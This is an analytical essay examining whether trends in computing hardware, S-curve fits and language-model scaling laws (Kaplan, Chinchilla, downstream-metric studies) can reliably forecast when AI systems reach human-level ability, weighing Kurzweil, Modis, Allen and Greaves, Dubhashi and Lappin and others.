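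Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage of transistors as they shrank them, so the transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. By the mid-2000s they couldn't lower it much further because the transistors leaked too much current, and a faster clock would have overheated the chip. An engineer who understood leakage could see this coming, but a forecaster extrapolating only from past clock speeds would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

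Trends can speed up as well as slow down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* says that the top speed of aircraft and spacecraft stopped rising quickly once people reached space, while the rate of improvement in DNA sequencing jumped several-fold.

Farmer and Lafond accept that such breaks happen. Their data include some, so the measured errors already allow for breaks of ordinary size and frequency. But a forecaster who knows something about a particular technology can do better than the average, as Farmer and Lafond do when they use a causal model to set a lower limit on the price of electricity from coal. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of this electricity, and the price of coal has shown no trend in 150 years. Even if power stations cost nothing to build and run, the electricity would still cost about 40% of what it does now.

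### Exponentials that turn out to be S-curves

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. Many follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is almost exponential.

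The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below its matching exponential always equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half. Hardware prices move by 20% or more from year to year for other reasons, so a forecaster would hardly notice a gap of 10%.

The two forecasts then diverge quickly. Suppose a technology is at a tenth of its ceiling and has been doubling every two years. Over the next twenty years, the exponential predicts about 1,000-fold growth and the logistic just under tenfold. Curves that agreed to within 10% on the past data now differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The random walk's error formula doesn't allow for this, because it treats the drift as constant.

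The ceiling is even harder to estimate if the curve isn't exactly logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, and even an infinite number of exact measurements couldn't distinguish them. This could easily happen in practice, because the first people to buy a new product often differ from those who buy it later, so early sales may contain no information about how many people will eventually want one.

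The sceptic can't simply fit an S-curve instead of an exponential. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, tried this against Kurzweil in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argued that every natural exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, and that Moore's law was close to its ceiling. Gordon Moore expected three more generations of chips, and Modis reasoned that slowing growth would make them amount to less than three doublings, which would be a factor of eight. The newest processor on his chart, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so a factor of eight allows at most about 25 billion.

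Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion transistors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the M3 Max includes a large graphics processor and Modis was plotting Intel's processors. But doubling every two years from Poulson would have given about 140 billion, so the exponential came much closer than the S-curve. Modis made the same mistake with the internet. He expected the share of people online to level off at 72% in the United States and 67% in the European Union, and at 33% elsewhere until a new wave of growth began. About nine in ten Americans and Europeans now use the internet, as do well over half of people elsewhere.

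This is a known weakness of S-curve forecasts. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs make a logistic curve flatten as early and as low as the data permit, and noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In one simulation, they fitted curves to five noisy points from a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, which improved to 1.04 when they gave the program the true growth rate. As a partial remedy, they cite Modis's own 2007 suggestion to make several fits and keep the one with the highest ceiling.

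Forecasts of "peak oil" have gone wrong in this way for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but world production kept rising, even as a growing number of papers predicted its imminent decline. In 2018, shale drilling took American production past its 1970 peak.

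Kurzweil's theory relies on new methods taking over as old ones level off, a process he calls a "cascade" of S-curves (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Chip makers have so far kept finding new methods. *The real cost of sequencing* likewise treats the computer industry's long exponential growth as the sum of many S-curves from separate innovations. Modis replies that the cascade itself follows a larger S-curve, which will also level off.

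Both are probably right, so we don't know when growth will level off. The next S-curve in the cascade needs an invention, which data from earlier inventions can't guarantee. A ceiling may also be too high to matter. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, argues that limits on chips, algorithms and data will stop AI somewhere near human level. A commenter agreed that growth will follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level. The post has no estimate of the ceiling that could settle the disagreement. S-curves fitted to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete have the same problem.

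The longest-running forecast of this kind recently reached its deadline. Around 1904, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that the world's coal output had been doubling about every ten years. Fisher and Severini recount that he turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", extended it to human thought, and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Twelve more doublings would have multiplied coal output by about 4,000, but it has grown only roughly tenfold since 1900.

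### Choosing the points and the measure

A forecaster also decides which quantity to plot and which data to include. The name "Moore's law" could have been used for the trend in clock speed, which ended in about 2004, or for the trend in transistor counts, which continued.

Moore's original doubling time of one year gives a trillionfold increase over 40 years, while the two years he later adopted gives a millionfold increase. Modis takes such revisions as a sign that growth was already slowing along an S-curve. They could also reflect how little data Moore had in 1965, when he had only a few years to work from. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* reports that by 2015 Intel's chief executive put the company's doubling time at closer to two and a half years. Going from two years to two and a half cuts the growth over twenty years from about 1,000-fold to about 250-fold.

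In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis complains that Kurzweil doesn't check his data carefully or estimate his uncertainties. The complaint about uncertainties is fair, because Kurzweil used correlation coefficients to show that his curves fitted, and almost any two steadily rising series correlate closely. Kurzweil plotted American economic output as an exponential, but Modis found that a logistic curve fitted it three times better on a stricter measure. However, a logistic curve has an extra parameter, so it should fit past data at least as well as an exponential. Nagy and colleagues had to discard a rule that fitted past data well but forecast badly. Modis's curve could also forecast badly, so it needs to be checked against later data.

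The choice of data matters most in Kurzweil's charts of milestones, which show the gaps between great events, from the first life to the computer, shrinking steadily towards the present. Anyone can check a machine's speed and price, but there is no such check on which events count as milestones in the history of the universe. Historians also remember more of the recent past, so a list of important events will cluster near the present even if nothing is speeding up.

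Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* explains that Modis tried to reduce the arbitrariness by combining lists from thirteen sources, including his own. He fitted a logistic curve to the combined list and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. Kurzweil used the same list as evidence of acceleration.

Modis returned to the dispute in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, twenty years after his first forecast. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he says none appeared. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. But someone who counts deep learning as a milestone and dates it to the 2010s can argue that the exponential trend held. Because the forecaster also decides whether the forecast came true, charts like these provide little evidence about the future of hardware.

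### An industry that aimed at its own trend

The mathematician Olle Häggström called Moore's law and similar trends "nice pieces of curve-fitting" and warned against treating them as laws of nature. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, which quotes him, adds that many companies adopted Moore's law as a goal, which made it partly self-fulfilling. *The real cost of sequencing* confirms that chip makers used the law to plan their research and development.

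The trend can still be useful for forecasting. If the makers of chips, tools and software all plan for the same schedule, each has a reason to keep to it, which should make the trend steadier. Farmer and Lafond's data show some sign of this. Across 53 technologies, they found that faster improvement went with more noise. Their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as transistors, but the actual σ for transistors was 0.24.

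But if planning kept the curve smooth, its smoothness is weak evidence about what happens when the plan becomes too expensive. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which is a thousandfold increase over forty years. Chip makers could pay for this only because their sales also grew enormously. To predict whether they will stay on schedule for another twenty years, a forecaster needs to estimate what the next factories will cost and who will buy the chips, which can't be worked out from the past curve alone.

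### Spending, power and memory in the 2020s

Training compute for the largest AI models has grown much faster than Moore's law, mostly because spending has risen. In Crox's check of Cotra's forecast, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms account for about a factor of three, which leaves about 3.6-fold yearly growth in the number of operations. The price of compute fell about as fast as Cotra expected, so compute per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. Spending on the largest training runs must then have grown about 2.7-fold a year, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in operations on a logarithmic scale.

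The record of falling costs gives only limited support to a forecast of AI compute, because Nagy, Farmer and Lafond tested the price of a unit of technology, not how many units people would buy. Farmer and Lafond remark that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion today and that spending keeps growing 2.7-fold a year. In less than six years, it will reach $300 billion, which is about 1% of the American economy and the cap that Cotra chose. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, and further gains must come mostly from better chips. Compute would then double about every two years and four months instead of every six and a half months. Over ten years, compute would grow about 340,000-fold if the trend continued uninterrupted, but about 5,000-fold with the cap.

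Developers could spend more than 1% if AI earned enough to pay for it, or investors could stop funding them long before spending reached that level. The forecast therefore depends on revenue, which charts of chip prices don't show.

Electricity is another limit. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and draws up to 400 watts. The B200, which customers began to receive around the start of 2025, is rated at about 2,250 trillion and draws up to 1,000 watts. It is about seven times as fast but does only about three times as much computation per unit of energy, an improvement of roughly 25% a year. A million B200s would need a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, before cooling.

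If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, energy efficiency improves by 25% a year and training runs don't get longer, the power needed for the largest run grows nearly threefold a year. Starting from a run that uses 100 megawatts, the largest run would use as much electricity as the entire United States in about eight years. Growth would have to slow well before then, because people can't build power stations and transmission lines nearly that fast.

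Memory speed has improved more slowly than calculation speed. The B200 can read data from its memory about five times as fast as the original A100, although it calculates seven times as fast. In some work, such as writing text one word at a time for a single user, the chip has to fetch a lot of data for each calculation, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. For such work, the increase in rated operations per second overstates how much more useful the new chip is.

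Some of the speed gains also come from using shorter numbers. Chip makers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now 4, and each halving roughly doubles the rated speed. Only two more halvings are possible, because the second would leave a single bit. A forecaster who plotted only each new chip's headline speed would include this gain in the trend and extend it for decades.

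## Why might more computing power not bring more intelligence?

Several critics of hardware forecasts say that even if computing power keeps doubling on schedule for another thirty years, the trend can't be used to predict when machines will be intelligent, because the data are about chips, not intelligence.

A formula makes the objection easier to see. Let A be the ability of the best AI system, and suppose that

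A = f(H, S, D)

where H is its computing power, S is the quality of its software and D is the data it learns from. A hardware chart gives H for past years, and extending the curve gives H for future years. To get from there to A, a forecaster has to know how S and D will change, and also has to know the function f. The critics argue that only a theory of how computing power produces intelligence could supply f, and nobody has one. A longer or smoother hardware record doesn't help, because all of it is about H.

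The problem would disappear if intelligence were simply processing power. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds "obvious weaknesses" in that idea, while agreeing with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth. But Kurzweil himself called brain-level hardware necessary and not sufficient, so he and his critics agree that intelligence also requires something else, though they disagree about how predictable that other factor is.

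### Analogy and cause

In *AI Dangers* (2017), the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin argue that forecasts like Kurzweil's rest on a "misplaced analogy" between the growth of hardware and the future growth of AI. They say that progress in AI has not been exponential "in any meaningful sense" and that it comes in irregular and often unexpected spurts, as breakthroughs in science and engineering generally do.

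One could argue by analogy that AI will improve exponentially because chips have. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh explains the appeal of this argument by citing Moore's law and the number of computations per joule of energy, which has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. Given these trends, it may seem reasonable to expect exponential growth from AI at some point. Walsh doubts that a runaway rise in intelligence will happen, though he doesn't predict that AI will stay below human level. Dubhashi and Lappin are right that the analogy is weak. Some technologies improve exponentially while others, like nuclear power, get more expensive, and we can't tell from the record of chips which group AI belongs to.

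Moravec and Cotra, however, treated computing power as something AI needs and asked when there would be enough of it. Their argument doesn't require AI and chips to resemble each other, so the objection that it relies on an analogy doesn't apply. Dubhashi and Lappin even concede part of the causal claim, writing that more processing power, especially from graphics chips, and large amounts of data had been "the driving force" behind the recent advances in deep learning.

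Dubhashi and Lappin's point about irregular spurts is also a weaker objection than it seems. Chips improved through separate inventions too, and their overall progress still followed a fairly smooth curve for decades. Dubhashi and Lappin propose no common scale for measuring overall AI progress, and without one, calling it irregular is as much an impression as calling it exponential.

They add that the laws of physics will eventually end Moore's law. This is an objection to extrapolating hardware growth, and it would apply even if f were known exactly. For the ultimate limits, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that an 18-month doubling time cannot last past 2250, and a looser limit of 600 years from Krauss and Starkman. Heat, cost and electricity supply will slow chip makers much sooner.

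### What has changed since 2017

Dubhashi and Lappin called the jump from deep learning to superintelligence "more than fanciful". They based this on the AI of their day, and most of their reasons are now out of date.

They said that almost all the advances had come from supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with what they show. Most of the world's data has no labels, so this looked like a severe limit. But a language model can learn from ordinary text by predicting the next word, and nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers still use human examples and ratings to refine their models afterwards, but most of the training no longer depends on them.

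They also said the advances were confined to narrow tasks such as recognising images. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each, and its successors can do far more. Their remark that learning algorithms did not work in a self-improvement loop is also out of date, since AI systems now write code that developers use to build the next ones.

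These changes weaken their conclusion about superintelligence much more than their point about hardware. In June 2017, four months after their article appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Nobody could have predicted from chip speeds that this design was coming, or how well it would work. But the transformer became so useful largely because developers could train it with enormous amounts of computing power.

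### Allen and Greaves on software and the brain

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a more detailed reason to distrust predictions based on hardware growth. They argued that running today's software faster is not enough, because somebody also has to write smarter software. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) discusses this passage.

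AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the rest of Allen and Greaves's case into steps. Programmers could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Understanding the brain that soon would require neuroscience to accelerate massively. Copying one would require knowing how its parts behave, which a scan doesn't show. They also thought AI research was a long way from building an equivalent, and they saw no sign of exponential progress in it.

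Allen and Greaves expected progress to stay slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, scientists who go deeper into a natural system typically need ever more specialised knowledge and complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that the brain's structure is "getting harder" to understand as researchers learn more about it. So each step would take more work than the last, whereas Kurzweil expected each step to make the next one easier.

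Both effects are plausible, and the essay doesn't measure either. AI Impacts points out that you can't predict whether researchers will reach a goal by a given date just from knowing that progress is slow and the goal is far away. You would need comparable measures of how far brain science and AI have come and how fast they are progressing.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*. He complains that Allen cites only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and ignores *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book Kurzweil wrote partly to answer the charge that software is "stuck in the mud". His best evidence that software improves quickly was a production-planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute by 2003. Of this 43-million-fold speedup, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000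 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

That example is a good answer to anyone who thinks software hardly improves. But researchers knew from the start exactly what the planning problem was and what counted as a correct solution, and nobody could define general intelligence that well. The example is also a problem for Kurzweil's own method, because if algorithms can contribute 43 times as much as processors, the processor curve is a poor guide to when a problem becomes solvable. Cotra's forecast later went wrong in this way, when algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

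Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that specifies it fits into about 50 million bytes after compression. That size limits how long the instructions for a brain can be, but a short program can still be very hard to discover, so we can't infer from it how long people will take to find one that works.

The weakest premise in Allen and Greaves's essay turned out to be that nobody could create the software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition." Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that a great deal of ability doesn't require deep understanding, but developers achieved that ability by training networks whose inner workings they still only partly understand, rather than by copying a brain. Allen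 and Greaves could answer that they meant software able to start an intelligence explosion, which is a higher standard than today's systems have clearly met. Even so, language models make it hard to insist that a theory of cognition has to come first.

Their argument about copying was stronger. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight because you would also need to know how the parts work together. Biologists have tried something similar with a worm.

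### The worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. Dubhashi and Lappin report that biologists had essentially finished mapping the connections between these neurons by 2006, but that the map had produced little understanding of the worm's brain.

Researchers have mapped the connections between neurons in the worm C. elegans, but when Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in 2017, no program reproduced everything the worm does. Computers were already fast enough by both Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates. Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, or about 300,000 for the worm. Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations per second for each connection, or about 1.4 million for the worm's roughly 7,000 connections. AI programs in 1998 ran at around 500 million instructions per second, hundreds of times more than either figure. The map shows which neurons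 connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change as the worm learns.

Simulating a worm is a small, fairly clean test of the hardware argument's second step, the claim that enough computing power yields matching intelligence. For at least two decades after the hardware became available, researchers still could not do it. However, this only tests copying an animal. Far more people work on useful AI than on simulated worms, and they can use any method.

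In Debunking Denialism, Emil Karlsson draws a different lesson from the same worm. It navigates, finds food and reproduces with only 302 neurons, so he concludes that intelligence is "not merely a matter of hardware". He is right, since 302 neurons wired at random would do none of these things. But adding neurons could still make a difference, and the worm can't do harder things such as play chess. If a good design can do so much with so few neurons, machines might reach human level before the date predicted from hardware growth, as Yudkowsky argued against Cotra. Karlsson's example, which he used to argue that the forecasters were too confident, therefore gives no reason to think that their predicted dates were too early.

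### Did Häggström contradict himself?

Karlsson also finds a "crucial contradiction" in Häggström's treatment of Moore's law. After calling the law curve-fitting in *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström uses a model based on it to show why an intelligence explosion might happen, and later lists the law among the empirical data behind current thinking about AI.

A fitted curve summarises real measurements, and people can use those measurements as evidence without believing that the curve is a law of nature. A doctor can take a child's growth chart seriously without expecting the child to keep growing at the same rate into adulthood. Häggström cited Moore's law to show that the study of an intelligence explosion is scientific, which is a weaker claim than that one will happen. Häggström (2013) had described himself as agnostic about whether one will.

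Karlsson has a better case against Yudkowsky's model, in which computers design faster computers. As explained earlier, the model needs an assumption about what causes Moore's law that the trend itself doesn't support. Häggström can fairly say that he was only illustrating how an explosion could work, but then he is assuming Moore's law rather than using it as evidence.

Karlsson also says that Häggström makes computing speed a key part of his definition of intelligence, but the definition Karlsson quotes, "efficient cross-domain optimization", doesn't mention speed. In a reply to a reader, Karlsson conceded that this entry was by far the weakest in his series, because he knew the subject less well.

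### Irrelevant, insufficient or unknown

People who say that hardware growth doesn't bring intelligence may mean that hardware is irrelevant, that it is necessary but not sufficient, or that nobody knows how ability depends on hardware beyond the observed range.

Hardware matters to AI progress. Dubhashi and Lappin credit processing power with driving the advances of the 2010s, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the scaling-up of computation "a critical driver of AI capability". Even when Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, that Moore's law is no use at all for predicting AI, he was talking about the timing of breakthroughs. Hardware can matter a great deal without letting us predict that timing, just as gunpowder can matter a great deal in war without letting us predict battles from how much of it is produced.

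Hardware is necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence, as Kurzweil, Bostrom and Vinge all accepted. This is a useful objection only if there is also a reason to think that the software will take a long time. Allen and Greaves tried to give one. The amount of hardware needed also depends on the software. Any program needs some computing power, but a better program needs less, so there may be no fixed amount that a forecaster can mark on a chart of hardware growth.

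The defensible version of this objection is that, although computing power has helped a lot so far, no one knows what another millionfold increase would do. Even for past increases, it is hard to tell how much computing power contributed, because software and data improved at the same time.

For example, suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one point to a test score, each doubling of software quality adds two, and both double every two years. Scores then rise by three points every two years. A forecaster who plots scores against computing power will see three points per doubling and attribute all three to hardware. If a company then runs the same software on 1,000 times as much computing power (about ten doublings), the score will rise by only 10 points, not the 30 he expects. His chart fits the past data perfectly, and it would keep predicting accurately as long as software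 quality doubled whenever computing power did. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique.

This version of the objection makes the date uncertain in both directions, because someone who doesn't know f can't know that it stays low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, accepted that nobody could say much about the distance to human-level AI, but guessed when pressed that it would take "many more centuries or millennia". Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. Dubhashi and Lappin reason much as Aaronson did when they rate the chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future as exceedingly small, partly because they think the case for it rests on "mere logical possibility".

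### Forecasting without a mechanism

Extrapolators can reply that people often predict things successfully without knowing what causes them. Babylonian astronomers had no theory of gravity, but they could predict eclipses because they knew that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts also worked reasonably well without a model of how factories improve. So the critics ask for too much if they insist on a theory of intelligence, because a regularity that has passed enough tests is sufficient for prediction.

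Decades of data show that computing power per dollar rises steadily with time, but the hardware forecasters mostly did not test how ability depends on computing power, which their argument also requires. Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines contains no measurements of ability. Moravec's evidence that AI programs improve as researchers get faster machines is more relevant, but it comes from years when software was improving too.

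A proper test would begin with a scale of ability that applies to both weak and strong systems. The writer Kevin Kelly doubts that a general scale exists, arguing on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions and that nobody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla along a single line. This is a serious problem for forecasts of "human-level intelligence", but a forecaster can avoid much of it by predicting a more specific ability. For an intelligence explosion, the ability that matters most is AI research, and a machine could be good at that while being worse than some animals at other things.

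To isolate the effect of computing power, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the software and training data fixed, or at least measure the effect of each separately. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs did this around 1980 with his chess program Belle. He played copies of it against each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched, and the copies that searched further were stronger. The result applies only to chess, but it avoids the problem with the historical record, where hardware and software improved together. Such measurements can also show that extra hardware helps less than people hoped. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites a finding that exponential hardware improvements brought only linear gains.

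Researchers also have to use a formula fitted to small systems to predict the scores of much larger ones before testing them, and they should publish the failed predictions as well as the successful ones. If the predictions have been accurate for systems with 100 times the computing power of any used to fit the formula, that is decent support for extrapolating another hundredfold, but much weaker support for extrapolating a millionfold.

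A passed test also covers only the conditions in which researchers ran it, and an intelligence explosion would change those conditions. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) observes that if chip designers are AIs that think faster whenever their chips get faster, Moore's law in a sense implies its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration instead of the usual slowdown. Even if ability still depended on computing power exactly as before, a forecaster could no longer use the old curve to predict the amount of computing power.

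## Do scaling laws supply the missing link between computing power and ability?

When Allen and Greaves, and later Dubhashi and Lappin, criticised hardware forecasts, nobody had a good measurement of how a general AI system improves when only its computing power changes. Researchers have since measured this for language models. They train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of compute, then fit a formula, called a scaling law, that relates the model's prediction error to its compute, size or data.

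Forecasting ability from hardware growth also requires that lower prediction error lead to higher test scores and that higher scores lead to useful ability, and the evidence gets weaker at each step.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is one half, and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The model's loss is its average error over text it didn't see in training.

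Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the researchers measured the loss on pages they had kept aside. With both axes logarithmic, the losses lay close to a straight line, as they do under a power law. For compute C, used as efficiently as possible, the fit was

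L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Models of equal size but very different depth and width differed by only a few per cent in loss.

Under this formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. A developer with a fixed budget, relying on chips that double in speed every two years, would need 40 years to halve the loss. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as it has in recent training runs, it would take about 11 years.

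Part of the loss can never be eliminated, because nobody can predict every next word. Strictly, the 11% cut applies only to the reducible part, but Kaplan's formula treats the whole loss as reducible. Kaplan and colleagues knew the loss couldn't keep falling this way. They calculated that their laws for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail by then. 10²⁴ FLOP is less than ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year.

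Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and from finite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a bigger model against more text. With the best split, the reducible error falls as compute to the power −0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154. Ten times the compute then removes 30% of the reducible error. For a model like Chinchilla, which the team trained to check its results, that is only about 4% of the total loss.

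Chinchilla also exposed a mistake in the earlier law. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers did roughly this, training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, clearly beat Gopher, which had four times the parameters and used the same compute.

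Kaplan's experiments used the same training schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs perform worse than they could have. Many of the models were also very small, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan did not count the parameters that store the vocabulary. So a line that was straight over many orders of magnitude still led developers to allocate their compute poorly for about two years. Hoffmann's data also bend slightly, and lines fitted to the small, middle and large runs give different projections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a theorem.

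### From prediction error to test scores

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models better at tasks people care about. Nobody could have predicted the size of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher on such tasks from the loss formula alone. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of less than 3%, but Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

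Scores can also jump while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A tester who looks only at final answers sees the ability appear rather suddenly. Grading the steps separately would show steadier progress, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), careful metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

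In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly, and on some tasks the models with lower loss did worse. Results also depended on the set-up, as scores on a common-sense test followed a clean scaling law in one study but went up and down in another that gave fewer answer choices. Some of these irregularities come from the studies more than from the models, since one task looked trendless only because the models tested on it were too similar in loss.

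Five months later a team at Apple got a much more encouraging result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. If Q is accuracy after correcting for lucky guesses, their law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

with A and α fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose that ten times the compute halves the right-hand side. A model that starts at 6% then goes to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases, which is an S-curve. The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict twelve benchmark scores for models with up to 6.7 times as much. They missed by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst benchmark, a set of school maths problems.

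These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Apple team used one training recipe and a dozen popular benchmarks, and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. The law works for abilities that models already have to some degree. It can't be used to predict when a model will first do something that no model can yet do, such as run AI research without people. At recent rates, 6.7-fold growth takes only about a year and a half, whereas Moravec and Cotra were forecasting decades ahead.

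Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI made a bolder forecast for GPT-4, predicting its success rate on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Results on individual problems didn't always follow the trend. This is close to the test a sceptic should ask for, and OpenAI's forecast passed it. But the forecast covered one kind of score, and OpenAI had full control of the training.

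Forecasters may not need a formula to extrapolate over short distances. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses other models' training records to learn how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for fitted logistic curves. The network predicts well without a theory, but it provides no formula that people could inspect to see why it works or to guess where it will stop working.

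Loss tracks ability most closely when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a close match between them on fixed data, even across different network designs. Developers change their data with nearly every new model, so the relation is weaker across past models than in controlled experiments. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) favours measures specific to each task, partly because general loss eventually stops being informative about a particular task.

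### From test scores to useful work

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) credits scaling laws with "empirical regularity" but is less confident in benchmarks. Leading tests often saturate within two years, and test questions have leaked into training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that developers can tune a model for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. It expects this to exaggerate progress only slightly, because models generalise to some extent, but says it can't quantify the effect. METR's time horizons are closer to real work because they are based on how long tasks take skilled people.

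In some older fields of computing, the output is useful in itself, so researchers can measure it directly instead of using a benchmark. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, along with chess and Go. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate and protein predictions that scored 6.7 points higher out of 100. At BP, it was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that were successful, although finding oil also got harder every year. In chess and Go, it was associated with gains of 242 and 246 points on the Elo scale used to rate players.

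So exponential growth in compute produced roughly linear gains. Hardware-based forecasts can accommodate this as long as compute keeps growing exponentially. But if chips stop getting cheaper, each step of the same size costs ten times as much as the one before, and Thompson and colleagues expect these rising costs to slow progress in many fields.

How disappointing "linear" improvement is depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four. Measured in odds, playing strength rises as a power of compute, which sounds much better. BP's success rate is less encouraging because it is capped at 100% and so can't rise by 43 percentage points more than twice.

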